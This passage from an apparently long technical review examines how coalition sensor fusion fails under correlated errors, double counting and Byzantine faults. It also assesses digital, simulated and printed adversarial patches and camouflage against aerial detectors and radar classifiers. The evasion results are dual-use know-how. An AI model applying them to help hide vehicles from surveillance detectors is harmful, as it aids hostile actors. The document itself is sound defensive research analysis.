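This is nearly fifty times higher, although the sensors' reports are the same. It is an example of common-cause failure. Adding a fourth sensor with the same weakness would raise the chance slightly, to 7.1%, because four sensors are all quiet over empty ground 65.6% of the time, compared with 72.9% for three, while the pattern silences all four every time. A fourth sensor that the pattern doesn't affect would cut the chance to 0.8%.

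The enemy also controls the share of launchers that carry the pattern, assumed here to be 5%. If the pattern works, more crews will use it. Once half of all launchers carry it, there is a 41% chance that a launcher is present when three sensors report nothing. Error rates measured last year would not reflect this change.

The transfer results in the previous section are one reason to expect models to share weaknesses, and ordinary errors provide further evidence. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) trained several kinds of image classifier on the same data and checked whether they failed on the same test images. The errors of two convolutional networks, a standard design for images, were highly correlated with each other but only weakly correlated with those of the other kinds of model. Allies that use different designs may therefore make somewhat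 independent errors even when their training data are the same. However, the models were small, not tuned for accuracy, and not under attack.

Developing models separately does not guarantee that they will fail independently either. He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which showed that separately written versions of a program can fail together. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) argues that even quite different AI models can fail together when they all work from the same faulty evidence. If three allies run three unrelated detectors on one commercial satellite image, a net that hides the launcher from the camera hides it from all three detectors.

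Different kinds of sensor should do better, but how much better has to be measured. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) concludes that developers can't assume errors are independent, even when networks use different sources of data. Its results don't directly cover sensors as physically different as a camera and a radar.

### Counting one report twice

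Two reports can also agree because both come from the same observation. With the error rates above, an alarm is nine times as likely over a launcher as over empty ground, so one alarm turns even odds into 9 to 1, a 90% chance that a launcher is there. Suppose country A sends its alarm to countries B and C, and B includes it in an assessment that it sends to C. If C treats A's alarm and B's assessment as independent, it raises the odds to 81 to 1, or 98.8%, despite having only one observation. Double counting also weakens the voting rules. Under a two-of-three rule, an attacker who fools A's sensor now controls two of the three reports and can cause a false alarm every time.

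*Avoiding Data Incest*, a tutorial for the open-source tracking library Stone Soup, simulates this kind of loop. One sensor sends data to a top-level fusion node both directly and through a second node, which combines it with another sensor's data. The top-level node's estimate then has less uncertainty than it does in a network without the loop, although the sensors' measurements are identical. The tutorial notes that a naive observer could mistake this for better performance. It removes the problem by cutting the sensor's link to the second node. In a coalition, that would mean asking an ally to give up a feed it may want for its own purposes.

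An alternative is to keep the loop and correct for it. If two parties' odds both include the same report, C can multiply their odds and divide by the odds that the shared report alone would give: 9 × 9 / 9 = 9. *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) explains the general form of this calculation. C must know exactly what the two parties have in common, which means tracking the provenance of every item. Without this tracking, the network eventually settles on beliefs that are overconfident and wrong.

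Sometimes an exact correction is impossible. In an example from *Online Reputation and Polling Systems* (2015), an original estimate reaches a final recipient directly and through several intermediaries. The recipient can subtract the repeats because it holds the original. Without the direct link, no exact correction exists. An ally could create this situation while trying to protect its data, by withholding a raw report from C but giving it to B and D, who both pass their conclusions to C. An enemy could create it by jamming the direct link. *Security Issues for Distributed Fusion in Coalition Environments* (Cirincione, Verma and colleagues, 2018) includes disrupted communication with fusion nodes among the threats to coalition systems.

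When nobody knows how much two reports overlap, the cautious option is to allow for complete overlap. Covariance intersection does this for position estimates, and Clark and Campbell used it to build a method for tracking many objects in *Integrating Covariance Intersection into Bayesian multi-target tracking filters*. The equivalent for odds is a weighted geometric mean, so two reports of 9 to 1 combine to 9 to 1. That is correct if they are the same report. If they are independent, the correct odds are 81 to 1, and the coalition gains nothing from its second sensor by using the cautious method.

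### How many faulty sources a rule can tolerate

Engineers have worked for decades on systems that tolerate faulty components, and their results hold under exact conditions. *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) treats each reading as an interval that contains the true value if the sensor is correct. If at most f of n sensors are wrong, the true value must lie in at least n − f of the intervals. The method returns the range between the lowest and highest points that lie in at least n − f intervals.

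For example, suppose three sensors place a launcher at 10.0–10.4, 10.2–10.6 and 12.0–12.4 kilometres along a road, and at most one is wrong. Only the stretch from 10.2 to 10.4 lies in two intervals, so the launcher must be there and the third reading must be wrong. An attacker who moved a reading by less, so that it still overlapped this stretch, would escape detection.

*Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval* (Rushby, 2002) confirmed with a machine-checked proof that the result always contains the true value if no more than f of the n sensors are wrong. But an interval can contain the true value and still be too wide to be useful. For the result to be no wider than the widest reading, f must be less than n/2. If faulty sensors can return very wide intervals undetected, f must be less than n/3 for a correct sensor's reading to limit the width, so tolerating one fault takes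 four sensors. In simulations with ten sensors, *Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks* (2022) found that Marzullo's method performed well with up to a third of them faulty.

Byzantine agreement deals with participants who tell different people different things. Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), set two conditions. All loyal recipients must act on the same message, and if the sender is loyal, that message must be the one the sender sent. With ordinary messages, reaching agreement despite m traitors requires at least 3m + 1 participants. This assumes that messages arrive intact, recipients know who sent them, and a missing message can be detected.

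Three participants therefore can't reliably agree if one of them is a traitor. If A tells B "launcher", but C tells B that A's message was "tanker", then either A or C is lying and B can't tell which. With unforgeable signatures, the loyal participants can agree however many traitors there are. If A signs two contradictory reports, B and C can compare them and see that A is the traitor.

None of this ensures that the report is true. Lamport and colleagues note that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that their method can only ensure that everyone uses the same ones. If a painted pattern fools A's detector, A will honestly sign "tanker" and send it to every ally, and they will all agree on the wrong label.

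He and Yu extend the theory to cover such cases. They allow for f hostile participants and up to e honest ones who endorse the same false statement, where e is a limit that holds with a stated probability. A false statement can then collect up to f + e signatures, so the required number must exceed f + e. With seven allies, one of them hostile and three honest ones whose detectors might fail together, at least five signatures would be required. A true report would then need support from five of the six honest allies, which may be hard to get. Setting e requires measuring how often the allies' models fail together, because the number of allies doesn't determine it.

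A third result concerns yes-or-no reports from many similar sensors, where a share α of the sensors is hostile and reverses its reports. With the error rates used above, the probability that a randomly chosen report is an alarm is 0.9(1 − α) + 0.1α if a launcher is there and 0.1(1 − α) + 0.9α if it isn't. At α = 0.5 the two are equal, so the reports carry no information. *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (2013) proves that one half is the smallest hostile share that can make the reports uninformative, if the sensors are identical and their observations are independent given whether a launcher is there. Reliable decisions remain possible below one half with enough sensors, according to *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025).

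The same work describes the Chair-Varshney rule, which is the best rule when nobody is hostile. It weights each report by the sensor's reliability, so it becomes a simple majority vote when all sensors have the same symmetric error rates. But one sensor with a 10% error rate outweighs two with 30%. An attacker therefore gains the most by fooling the most reliable sensor, unless the weights change with each contributor's behaviour, as in trust-weighted fusion.

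These results apply poorly to noisy classifiers. Marzullo's and Lamport's guarantees assume that faulty sources may do anything and working sources are right, but a working classifier is often wrong. If seven classifiers each have a 10% error rate and the guarantee holds for up to two faults, more than two will be wrong 2.6% of the time, even with no attacker and independent errors. If one is hostile, the guarantee fails whenever two or more of the other six err, which happens 11.4% of the time. At a 30% error rate, which is plausible for vehicles under netting, it would fail 35% of the time with no attacker.

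Evasion also lets an enemy cause faults without taking over any sources. The limits suit an enemy who takes over contributors one by one, since each takeover requires effort. A single painted truck can make all seven classifiers wrong about that truck and leave them working normally on everything else, so there is no fixed f to plan for. The limits are also hard to apply to labels. Marzullo's paper covers continuous quantities such as position and temperature, and left yes-or-no sensors to later work. "Launcher" and "tanker" have no overlap to calculate, and a confidence of 0.71 carries no guarantee like that of a correct interval, which contains the true value.

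### Early, middle and late fusion

So far, each sensor has delivered a finished report, but systems can also combine data earlier. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of fusion in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*. Early fusion joins raw inputs or simple features before one model processes them. Middle fusion extracts features from each input separately and then merges them. Late fusion keeps the inputs separate until near the output, and often combines only predictions.

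Late fusion suits allies because it needs little bandwidth and lets each nation keep its raw data. But a faint camera trace and a faint radar echo from the same vehicle may both fall below their thresholds and be dropped, even though a model that received both might have found it. Early and middle fusion are more likely inside one nation's system, so a single report that C receives may already combine data from several sensors.

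Combining inputs inside a model does not, by itself, make it hard to fool. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, tested detectors that used a camera image, a depth map from a laser scanner and a stereo depth map computed from a pair of camera images. With middle fusion, which combines the inputs partway through the network, average precision for cars was 93.5 out of 100. Attacking one input alone reduced it to 14.3 for the camera image, 1.6 for the laser map and 3.6 for the stereo map. Averaging the outputs of three separate networks did no better. Averaging, unlike voting, puts no limit on one input's influence. For example, if two networks give a launcher scores of +2 and the attacker drives the third to −10, the average is −2.

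A jointly trained model may even rely most on its weakest input. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, analyse a model with two inputs. Leaving out a constant, the correct label's lead over its nearest rival is

c₁m₁ + c₂m₂,

where m is the margin by which each input favours the correct label and c is the weight the model gives that input. If a change of one unit in input 1 can shift its margin by at most t₁, then an attack on input 1 alone must be at least as large as the lead divided by c₁t₁.

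Suppose both margins are 1, and the model gives the camera a weight of 3 and the radar a weight of 1, for a lead of 4. If the camera's margin can shift by 10 per unit of change and the radar's by 2, the guarantee covers camera attacks up to 4 / 30 = 0.13 units and radar attacks up to 4 / 2 = 2 units. Training sets the weights by how useful each input is on ordinary data, whether or not it is easy to disturb. Once the more heavily weighted input is enough to classify most training examples, the model also learns little from the other input, whose margin stays small. The guarantees are only lower limits, and a unit of change in an image is not directly comparable with a unit of change in a radar signal.

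Zhou and colleagues found a similar imbalance in five models that combine camera and radar data from cars. In one distance-estimating model, strong motion blur in the camera image multiplied the average error by five, while deleting 70% of the radar points raised it by only 3%. The attacks were blurs, lens distortions and altered or missing radar points, none of them designed to exploit a specific model. The results therefore show heavy reliance on the camera, but they don't show that the radar input would withstand a tailored attack.

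Their explanation of how the detectors work is more worrying for anyone trying to find hidden objects. Many fusion detectors first propose objects from the camera image and then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. If a pattern hides the launcher from the camera, the detector makes no proposal and discards the radar echo that could have revealed the launcher. When someone is trying to hide an object, such a detector therefore behaves much like the rule that requires every sensor to agree. Data from ships' cameras, radar and transponders could be used to test this outside road traffic.

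When one input is attacked, the others may still contain enough information for a correct answer. When Yang and Lin's team trained models without the attacked input, average precision for cars stayed above 90. They then trained a fusion model to detect which of its three inputs disagreed with the other two and ignore it. It scored between 85.1 and 89.8 under attack, even when the attacker knew about the defence, and 90.6 on unaltered data. But the attacks were made digitally and changed only one input at a time. Two of the three inputs came from cameras, and a pattern painted on a real vehicle could alter both, making the laser scanner the input that disagreed with the other two.

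## Laboratory and outdoor tests on aerial and radar images

A weakness that several allies' models share matters only if an enemy can exploit it outside a laboratory. Most published tests start from a finished image file, in which the attacker can set every pixel exactly. Fewer use simulated scenes or scale models, and only a handful of teams have printed a pattern, put it on a real vehicle and filmed it from the air. *CBA* (2023), which describes an attack on aerial detectors, called physical tests in this field scarce. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) still described most of the evidence as digital. The attacks' effects generally shrink as the tests become more realistic, although some of the apparent shrinkage comes from better controls.

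### What a control is for

A sheet of paper on a vehicle hides part of it, whatever is printed on the sheet. Suppose a detector finds 100 vehicles in unaltered images. It misses 30 of them when each carries a computed pattern, and 20 when each carries a plain sheet of the same size. The plain sheet is the control, so the computed pattern accounts for only 10 of the 30 misses.

This distinction matters for fixing the detector. Of the 30 missing vehicles, training it on computed patterns would recover at most 10. To find the other 20, the detector must recognize partly covered vehicles, which it will also encounter under tarpaulins and branches. The distinction also matters to a coalition, because a computed pattern must transfer to an ally's detector to harm it, while a plain cover need not.

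The control also shows whether an enemy has any reason to use an adversarial attack. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* that such attacks should be taken seriously only if they work about as well as simple camouflage and decoys, or better.

### Altered photographs

Two teams pasted both computed and random patterns into overhead photographs and measured the detectors' average precision. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) tried three designs on pictures of a street taken from about 40 metres up. They had full knowledge of their detector, a YOLOv3 model adapted to overhead views. Hartnett's team, mostly from the American research institute RAND, attacked several versions of Faster R-CNN, also with full knowledge.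 One version was trained on photographs of cars taken from aircraft, and another on photographs of a single military vehicle taken by a low-flying drone.

| Test | Unaltered | Random pattern | Computed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woo and Lee, first design | 56% | 20% | 6% |
| Woo and Lee, second design | 56% | 27% | 7% |
| Woo and Lee, third design | 56% | 40% | 11% |
| Hartnett and colleagues, aircraft photographs, small pattern | 45% | 40% | 19% |
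| Hartnett and colleagues, aircraft photographs, large pattern | 45% | 27% | 0% |
| Hartnett and colleagues, drone photographs, small pattern | 71% | 71% | 14% |
| Hartnett and colleagues, drone photographs, large pattern | 71% | 71% | 2% |

The two teams calculated average precision differently, so rows can be compared only within each team's results. The share of the damage that a random pattern can cause varies widely. With Woo and Lee's first design, it accounts for 36 of the 50 points lost. They conclude that the computed patterns caused most of the drop, which fits their third design but is hard to reconcile with the first. Their other measure, the average fall in the detector's confidence, supports their conclusion better. The first design lowered confidence by 73% when computed and by 29% when random.

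In Hartnett's last row, average precision collapsed because the detector reported vehicles that weren't there. It still found most of the real ones, and its average recall, the share of real vehicles it found, fell only from 77% to 73%. On a shared map, this attack would produce many false entries around a launcher that was still visible. The large pattern instead hid vehicles from the detector trained on aircraft photographs, cutting its recall from 62% to 1%. A single score can therefore fail to show whether an attack hides real objects or creates false detections.

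Covering the whole vehicle gives an attacker more pixels to work with. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to repaint cars in aerial photographs of New Zealand, at 12.5 centimetres per pixel. The US Army Research Laboratory funded the work, and two of its staff took part. The generator made each car resemble either its surroundings or something common in that kind of scene, while lowering a known detector's confidence. On 728 test images, average precision for Faster R-CNN fell from 98.3% to 18.3% with the first approach and to 27.5% with the second. Two patch-based methods left it at 89% or higher.

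The repainted cars also fooled detectors that the generator had not been trained against. Cars repainted to fool Faster R-CNN reduced YOLOv8's average precision from 95.4% to 19.3%, a much stronger transfer than most of the patch studies found. This looks bad for allies who rely on having different detectors, but some of the transfer may be ordinary camouflage. The main comparison is with unaltered cars, and a car that has taken on the colours of a field should be harder for any detector to find, with or without a computed pattern. Separating the two effects would require comparing each car with one repainted in the same style by a generator trained without a detector.

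Fang's method also edits each photograph separately, whereas a real vehicle has the same paint in every photograph. Shrestha and colleagues measured the difference this makes, using 24 overhead views in which a model correctly outlined the vehicle. When they computed a separate pattern for each view, with no limits on colour or detail, the model lost 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the area the pattern covered. With a single pattern shared by all vehicles and views, it lost only 6.5%. Under the limits of a real printer, the figures were 26% and 3%. A picture in which a small patch makes a whole truck disappear may therefore be genuine but provide little evidence about a printed sheet, if the patch was computed for that picture alone.

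### Simulated scenes

A simulator lets researchers repeat the same view with and without a pattern, which nobody can do exactly outdoors. In the most careful test of this kind, Shrestha and colleagues rendered a city with ten vehicles, computed a pattern using seven of them, and tested it on 2,534 views of the other three, a box truck and two pickups. The virtual camera looked down from heights of 19 to 63 metres, at angles of 0 to 70 degrees from vertical. The weather was always clear and the camera never shook.

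The tests covered four detectors and seven segmentation models, which label every pixel in an image instead of drawing boxes. One segmentation model takes its label as a text prompt and was tested with three prompts, making thirteen test conditions in all. The attack used full knowledge of one detector and one segmentation model, so results on the other nine depend on transfer. An attack counted as a success if the model found the vehicle in the unaltered view but missed it in the altered one. The control was an ordinary design of the same size on the same vehicle.

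The table gives results for a pattern restricted to colours that a particular printer could reproduce. The net figures are in percentage points and may be 0.1 higher or lower than the difference between the rounded rates.

| Model | Type | Lost with computed pattern | Lost with ordinary design | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 | Segmentation | 76.8% | 17.3% | 59.6 |
| FCN-R50 | Segmentation | 19.3% | 1.2% | 18.1 |
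| SegFormer-B0 (known to attacker) | Segmentation | 12.7% | 0.1% | 12.7 |
| SegFormer-B2 | Segmentation | 1.7% | 0.0% | 1.7 |
| CLIPSeg, prompt "a car" | Segmentation from text | 43.3% | 32.6% | 10.6 |
| RetinaNet (known to attacker) | Detector | 5.1% | 3.4% | 1.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | Detector | 2.9% | 1.1% | 1.8 |
| FCOS | Detector | 5.3% | 4.9% | 0.4 |
| YOLOv8n | Detector | 4.1% | 3.7% | 0.5 |

The attack had little effect on the detectors. On three of the four, the ordinary design accounted for about two-thirds or more of the losses. The best net result was 2.6 points, against YOLOv8n, from a second pattern that was allowed to use colours the printer couldn't reproduce. Although the attacker had full knowledge of RetinaNet, the pattern was not clearly more effective against it than against the detectors it reached by transfer.

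DeepLabv3 found the vehicle in only 27% of the unaltered views, compared with 85% to 88% for FCN-R50 and SegFormer-B2. Its net loss of 59.6% of those views makes it look far weaker than the other models, but amounts to only about 16% of all the views. An ordinary cargo marking made CLIPSeg lose a third of the vehicles, so reporting its 43% loss without this control would have exaggerated the effect of the computed pattern about fourfold.

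Restricting the pattern to printable colours affected models differently. Over three repeated runs, DeepLabv3 missed the vehicle 12.0 points more often with the printable pattern than with the unrestricted one, the largest gain on any model. CLIPSeg missed it less often by about the same amount, and on the detectors the two patterns were within two points of each other. Shrestha and colleagues tested two possible explanations for the gain and ruled out both, so nobody can yet predict from a printer's limits which ally's model would suffer more. Other practical limits clearly weakened the attack. In one matched pair of smaller patterns, adding all the limits at once cut success against SegFormer-B0 from 4.2% to 0.1%.

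Height and angle mattered more than lighting. In views from nearly overhead, SegFormer-B0 lost the vehicle 69% of the time at heights of 19 to 30 metres and 4% of the time at 50 to 63 metres. Across all heights, the attack's success rate fell from 29% within ten degrees of vertical to zero beyond sixty degrees. The ordinary design had almost no effect at any height or angle, so the decline was in the computed pattern's own effect. Each pixel covers more ground as the camera climbs, so the camera records less fine detail.

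SegFormer-B0 outlined the box truck better with the computed pattern on it than in the unaltered view. The model tended to miss much of the truck's large blank body, and almost any object placed there helped. Even a grey square improved the outline in 96% of views. The computed pattern helped less than the ordinary design did, which suggests that it interfered with the outlining, but not enough to cancel the benefit of having an object on the body.

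All of these rates are uncertain because the 2,534 views come from only three test vehicles, which makes them much weaker evidence than single views of that many different vehicles. A fourth vehicle that behaved like the box truck could shift the rates noticeably.

*Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) studies whole-vehicle camouflage in CARLA, a simulator for self-driving cars. Its method raised the average attack success rate over earlier methods by 13.46% across distances and 11.03% across viewing angles. The paper also notes that patterns that work from one angle can conflict with those needed for another, which helps explain why a single paint job does worse than a pattern made for one picture. The study compares attacks only with each other, so it can't show how much any of them improves on ordinary paint.

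### Scale models

Shrestha and colleagues then printed the pattern and photographed it on two die-cast toy vehicles. A small object near the camera can cover as many pixels as a large one far away, so a toy can stand in for a vehicle seen from tens of metres up. They took 24 pairs of photographs, each pair from a single position, with and without the pattern. In 21 pairs, the equivalent height for a real vehicle fell within the simulated range. The detector found the vehicle in both photographs of all 21 pairs.

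No successes in 21 attempts doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. The largest rate that would still produce such a result 5% of the time is

1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 13.3%.

The rate in comparable simulated views was 12.1%, just below this limit. If printed patterns had the same true rate, the chance of seeing no successes would be 0.879²¹ = 6.7%. The test found no sign that the attack carries over from simulation to print, but it can't rule out that it carries over in full. Shrestha and colleagues acknowledge this and estimate that settling the question would take about 100 pairs.

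Even the 13.3% limit may be too low. The formula treats the 21 pairs as independent, but they came from only seven camera positions and two toys. If photographs from the same position tend to succeed or fail together, the test is closer to seven attempts, and the same formula gives a limit of 35%. One success did occur, at a shorter distance than the simulated range, which would fit the decline with height. Results from toys are also weak evidence about full-size vehicles, whose surfaces reflect light differently, and Shrestha and colleagues warn against applying the limit to them.

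The segmentation models, which had shown the largest effects in simulation, were never tested physically. The segmentation model outlined the toy well enough in only 5 of the 24 unaltered photographs for an attack to count. The printed test therefore covered the type of model on which the simulated pattern had barely worked.

Fang and colleagues also used models, but projected the patterns onto them instead of printing them. They 3D-printed cars like those in the New Zealand photographs, fixed them to a white board, projected the repainted images onto them and photographed the result with a phone. The detector's confidence was clearly lower than with projections of the unaltered cars, a comparison that is a fair control for any effect of the projector itself. But the projector placed each image precisely on the car it was made for, and the test did not include changes in camera height or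 weather. The experiment is best read as evidence that the patterns still lower the detector's confidence when photographed.

### Printed patterns filmed from the air

The strongest outdoor evidence for a physical effect comes from an Australian study, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021). Du, Chen and colleagues attacked a YOLOv3 car detector, using full knowledge of the model. They computed patterns from photographs of a street, taken from a tenth-floor balcony 40 metres up, and of a car park, taken from a drone at 60 metres. They then printed the patterns, returned to both places with three of their own cars, and filmed the cars with and without the patterns.

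The main measure was the detector's average confidence that an object was present, as a percentage of its confidence for the same car without a pattern. On the street, one design reduced it to between 20% and 34%. In the car park, the same type of design reduced it to 21% for a blue car in the shade, 51% for a grey car in the sun and 75% for a white car in the sun. Even without a pattern, the detector was less confident about the blue car than about the other two. A second design, tried only on the street, reduced it to 43% for one car and 75% for another.

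With the usual detection threshold of 0.5, a car that normally scores 0.9 would drop to about 0.2 at the stronger end of the range and go undetected. At the weaker end it would score 0.67 on average and still be detected, though perhaps not in every frame. Du and colleagues therefore showed that a printed pattern can hide some cars from a known detector in a place where the attacker has rehearsed.

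The outdoor tests did not include cars covered with random printed patterns. In the digital tests, random patterns lowered confidence by 29% on the street and 51% in the car park, while computed patterns lowered it by 71% and 88%. If printed patterns behave the same way, a good part of the outdoor effect came from covering the car. On the street, though, the first design lowered confidence much more than random patterns did in the digital test, so covering the car probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

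Digital tests alone would also have misranked the two designs as physical threats. The second design did better than the first in digital tests, lowering confidence by 81% against 71%, but did worse when printed. Woo and Lee suggest that it depended more on exact alignment with the car, which is easy to guarantee in an image file.

Woo and Lee's paper and Du's should count as one outdoor experiment. All eleven values in Woo and Lee's table of physical results are the same as Du's, the table cites Du's paper, and the numbers of video frames also match. Shrestha and colleagues cite Woo and Lee and Hartnett as two independent studies pointing to a gap between digital and physical results, but only Hartnett's study gives independent support.

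Such experiments have become a template. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of defences, takes its set-up from earlier work, in which an attacker computes a pattern, prints it and tries to hide a car from a fixed camera above a street. The study excludes partly hidden cars and patterns. That makes sense for a test of defences, which needs attacks that work, but branches would often partly hide a launcher at the edge of a wood and any pattern on it.

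In the hardest test, Hartnett and colleagues fixed printed patterns to a Jeep, laid others along its route through the Californian desert, and filmed it from a drone, mostly at about 120 metres. The 22 videos included glare, dust and trees that partly hid the vehicle. They ran all four of their detectors on the footage and found no frame in which a pattern worked as intended.

They then checked their procedure for mistakes. When they photographed the printed patterns close up with a phone, the detector reported many objects that weren't there, so printing had not destroyed the patterns. A pattern pasted digitally into a desert picture also worked, so the desert had not caused the failure. But patterns on the Jeep failed even in a phone photograph. Their best explanation is scale, because in one digital test, shrinking either the pattern or the picture around it to 89.5% of its size removed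 the effect completely.

The 2026 paper closest to a military use is *VFACamou*, in which Yan, Liu and colleagues computed clothing patterns in military colours for soldiers on foot. They first tested the patterns on digital figures. Faster R-CNN, the detector used in the computation, missed the person 93% of the time. Among detectors not used in the computation, one missed the person wearing the same pattern 96% of the time and another 40%. A drone then filmed a person wearing the printed clothes outdoors. Yan and colleagues report strong results across five detectors, but they filmed only one person and give no miss rate for the same person in plain clothes. A distant person in an awkward pose is hard to detect anyway, so the size of the effect is unknown. The digital tests also used views from only 2 to 18 degrees of elevation, much closer to the view from a low hill than to one from overhead.

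### Why the outdoor results disagree

| | Du and colleagues | Hartnett and colleagues | Shrestha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Three cars | One Jeep | Two toy vehicles |
| Height | 40 m and 60 m | Mostly about 120 m | Equivalent to 21–49 m |
| Images used to compute the pattern | The same two places | Other collections of overhead images | A simulated city |
| What counted as an effect | Lower average confidence | A visible change in the output | A lost detection |
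| Result | Confidence fell to 20–75% of normal | None found in 22 videos | None in 21 pairs |

Preparation probably explains much of the difference between Du's and Hartnett's results. Du's team knew the location, the camera height and the detector. Hartnett's patterns came from other image collections and were first tried in the desert on the day of filming. Hartnett's team also mostly skipped averaging over varied conditions, which Athalye and colleagues had done for their printed turtle. The team included changes of scale for one pattern, with no visible improvement. A state with time and money could prepare better than Hartnett's team, but it would rarely know an ally's detector and the satellite's exact view as well as Du's team knew theirs.

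The size of the pattern relative to the scene also differed. Hartnett's team computed one of their patterns on satellite images in which it covered an area about forty times as wide as the sheet they later printed. A change of about a tenth was enough to defeat a digital pattern, so failure after such a large mismatch is unsurprising. Du's team matched the size of the digital pattern to the printed one. In the digital tests, larger patterns generally did more damage, but so did larger random patterns, which is another reason to compare patterns only with controls of the same size.

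Height may also explain some of the results, but not all of them. Shrestha's simulated attack had nearly stopped working at 60 metres, and most of Hartnett's footage was shot from twice that height. But Du's pattern cut the detector's confidence in one car by almost four-fifths from 60 metres, and Hartnett's pattern failed on the Jeep even in a phone photograph. The direct factor is the number of pixels covering the pattern, which depends on the camera and lens as well as the height.

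The teams also measured different things. A car whose score falls from 0.9 to 0.67 adds to the effect in Du's tests. Shrestha and colleagues would count it as a failed attack, and Hartnett's team might not have noticed it, because they looked for false detections and missing objects. The attack by Hartnett's team also had a different purpose, which was to create false detections on the pattern and suppress real ones nearby. They fixed the pattern to the Jeep mainly to film it against many backgrounds. Some of their detectors were also weak, labelling the Jeep a "haul truck" or a building.

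All the samples are small, even when they contain many frames. Du's 4,699 street frames with patterns are about three minutes of video at 25 frames per second, and neighbouring frames are almost identical. They show cars the team chose, at one location. Such footage can prove that an effect exists for these cars, but estimating a reliable success rate for vehicles in general would require many more vehicles, places and days.

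None of these teams filmed a printed pattern from a satellite, so the public evidence for a working printed attack is much thinner for satellite images than for low-flying drones. The camera in Shrestha's simulation records about 5.6 centimetres of ground per pixel from 40 metres up, while the satellite in the missile launcher example records 50 centimetres. An area that fills 1,000 pixels in the first image fills about 13 in the second, which leaves room for little more than a few blocks of colour. An enemy could cover more of the vehicle or the ground around it, but the result would be closer to ordinary camouflage.

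Coalitions still lack an experiment that films a printed pattern once and runs the footage through several nations' own detectors. Hartnett's team ran four detectors on the same footage, but the patterns failed against all of them, so the test could not show whether a pattern that fools one detector also fools others. Yan's results on five detectors come closest, but they lack a control to show how much of the detectors' shared failure the pattern caused.

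### How a radar image arises

A camera records light from the scene, whereas a synthetic aperture radar sends out its own radio pulses, usually to one side of its path, and records the echoes. The delay of an echo gives the distance to whatever reflected it. The radar can distinguish two objects if their distances from it differ by at least c / (2B), where c is the speed of light and B is the pulse's bandwidth, the width of the band of frequencies it contains. For a bandwidth of 600 megahertz, that is 25 centimetres.

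Finding the position along the path is harder, because a satellite 600 kilometres away with a five-metre antenna and a wavelength of three centimetres lights up a strip of ground about 3.6 kilometres wide. As the radar moves, its distance to each point on the ground changes in a slightly different way, and so does the phase of the echo, the point in its cycle at which the wave arrives. A computer compares the whole series of echoes with the series that a reflector at each position would have produced. The resulting image is as sharp as one from an antenna as long as the stretch of path over which the echoes were collected, which is the "synthetic aperture" of the name.

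A radar image of the launcher looks nothing like a photograph. Corners where metal surfaces meet send much of the pulse straight back and appear as bright points. A smooth, slanted panel may reflect the pulse away and look dark. The area behind the launcher, which the pulses don't reach, appears as a shadow. Turning the vehicle by a few degrees can make some bright points vanish and others appear. Colour has almost no effect, so a printed pattern that fools a camera should be nearly invisible to the radar unless the material changes the echo.

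### Why altered radar pixels may be impossible to build

The crew of a launcher can't edit the pixels of a radar image any more than those of a photograph. An attacker with the finished image file could compute a change that fools the classifier, but the crew often couldn't build an object that would produce it.

One obstacle to physically reproducing a computed change in a radar image is that a single reflector affects more than one pixel. Its echo spreads over neighbouring pixels in a shape that depends on the radar and its processing, with faint side lobes further out. A change that brightens one pixel and darkens the next may therefore be impossible to produce with any arrangement of reflectors.

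Echoes also combine as waves, so two equally strong reflectors in the same pixel can make it four times as bright as one would, or cancel each other and leave it dark. At a wavelength of three centimetres, moving one reflector 7.5 millimetres further from the radar is enough to switch between these results, because it lengthens the round trip by half a wavelength. To darken a pixel deliberately, the crew would have to control distances to within millimetres, for a satellite whose exact path they may not know. Brightening the shadow is difficult because the radar pulse doesn't reach it.

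Success rates for digital attacks predict results in the field even less well for radar images than for photographs. An attacker can print the colours computed for a photograph, at least approximately, but a radar attack has to start with echoes that something could physically produce and then work out how the processing would turn them into an image.

### Attacks on radar classifiers

*SAIPAS* (2025) reports a success rate of 69.1% against one network, in simulation and with full knowledge of the network. That rate is high enough to take seriously, but these conditions are the most favourable for an attacker. An ally's classifier would usually be a different network, and in a real radar pass the attacker would be uncertain of the angle and have imperfect knowledge of the signal. Like a test with printed sheets, a radar test also needs a control, in this case echoes of equal strength in random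 arrangements, because any strong extra echo near a vehicle may disrupt a classifier.

In 2026, researchers also studied attacks that resemble jamming. By transmitting a signal, an attacker can add energy to parts of the image that the vehicle's own reflections would leave dark. Unlike ordinary jamming, the worrying version would leave a plausible image and change only the label. The attacker would have to match the radar's signal closely, and the transmission might reveal the attacker to other receivers.

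Other work from 2026 indicates that radar classifiers rely on the ground around a vehicle as well as on the vehicle itself. This can easily happen when a training collection shows each type of vehicle on its own piece of ground. The texture of the ground then predicts the label, and a classifier can score well in tests on the same collection without having learned much about vehicles. Moving the launcher to another field may therefore change the label, even without an attacker.

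Dependence on the background also makes attack results harder to interpret. If an added echo beside the vehicle changes the label, it may have done so by altering the background the classifier relies on, and the same attack might fail against a classifier trained on more varied scenes. Testing each ally's classifier on vehicles in places absent from its training data would reveal much of this dependence without adversarial examples.

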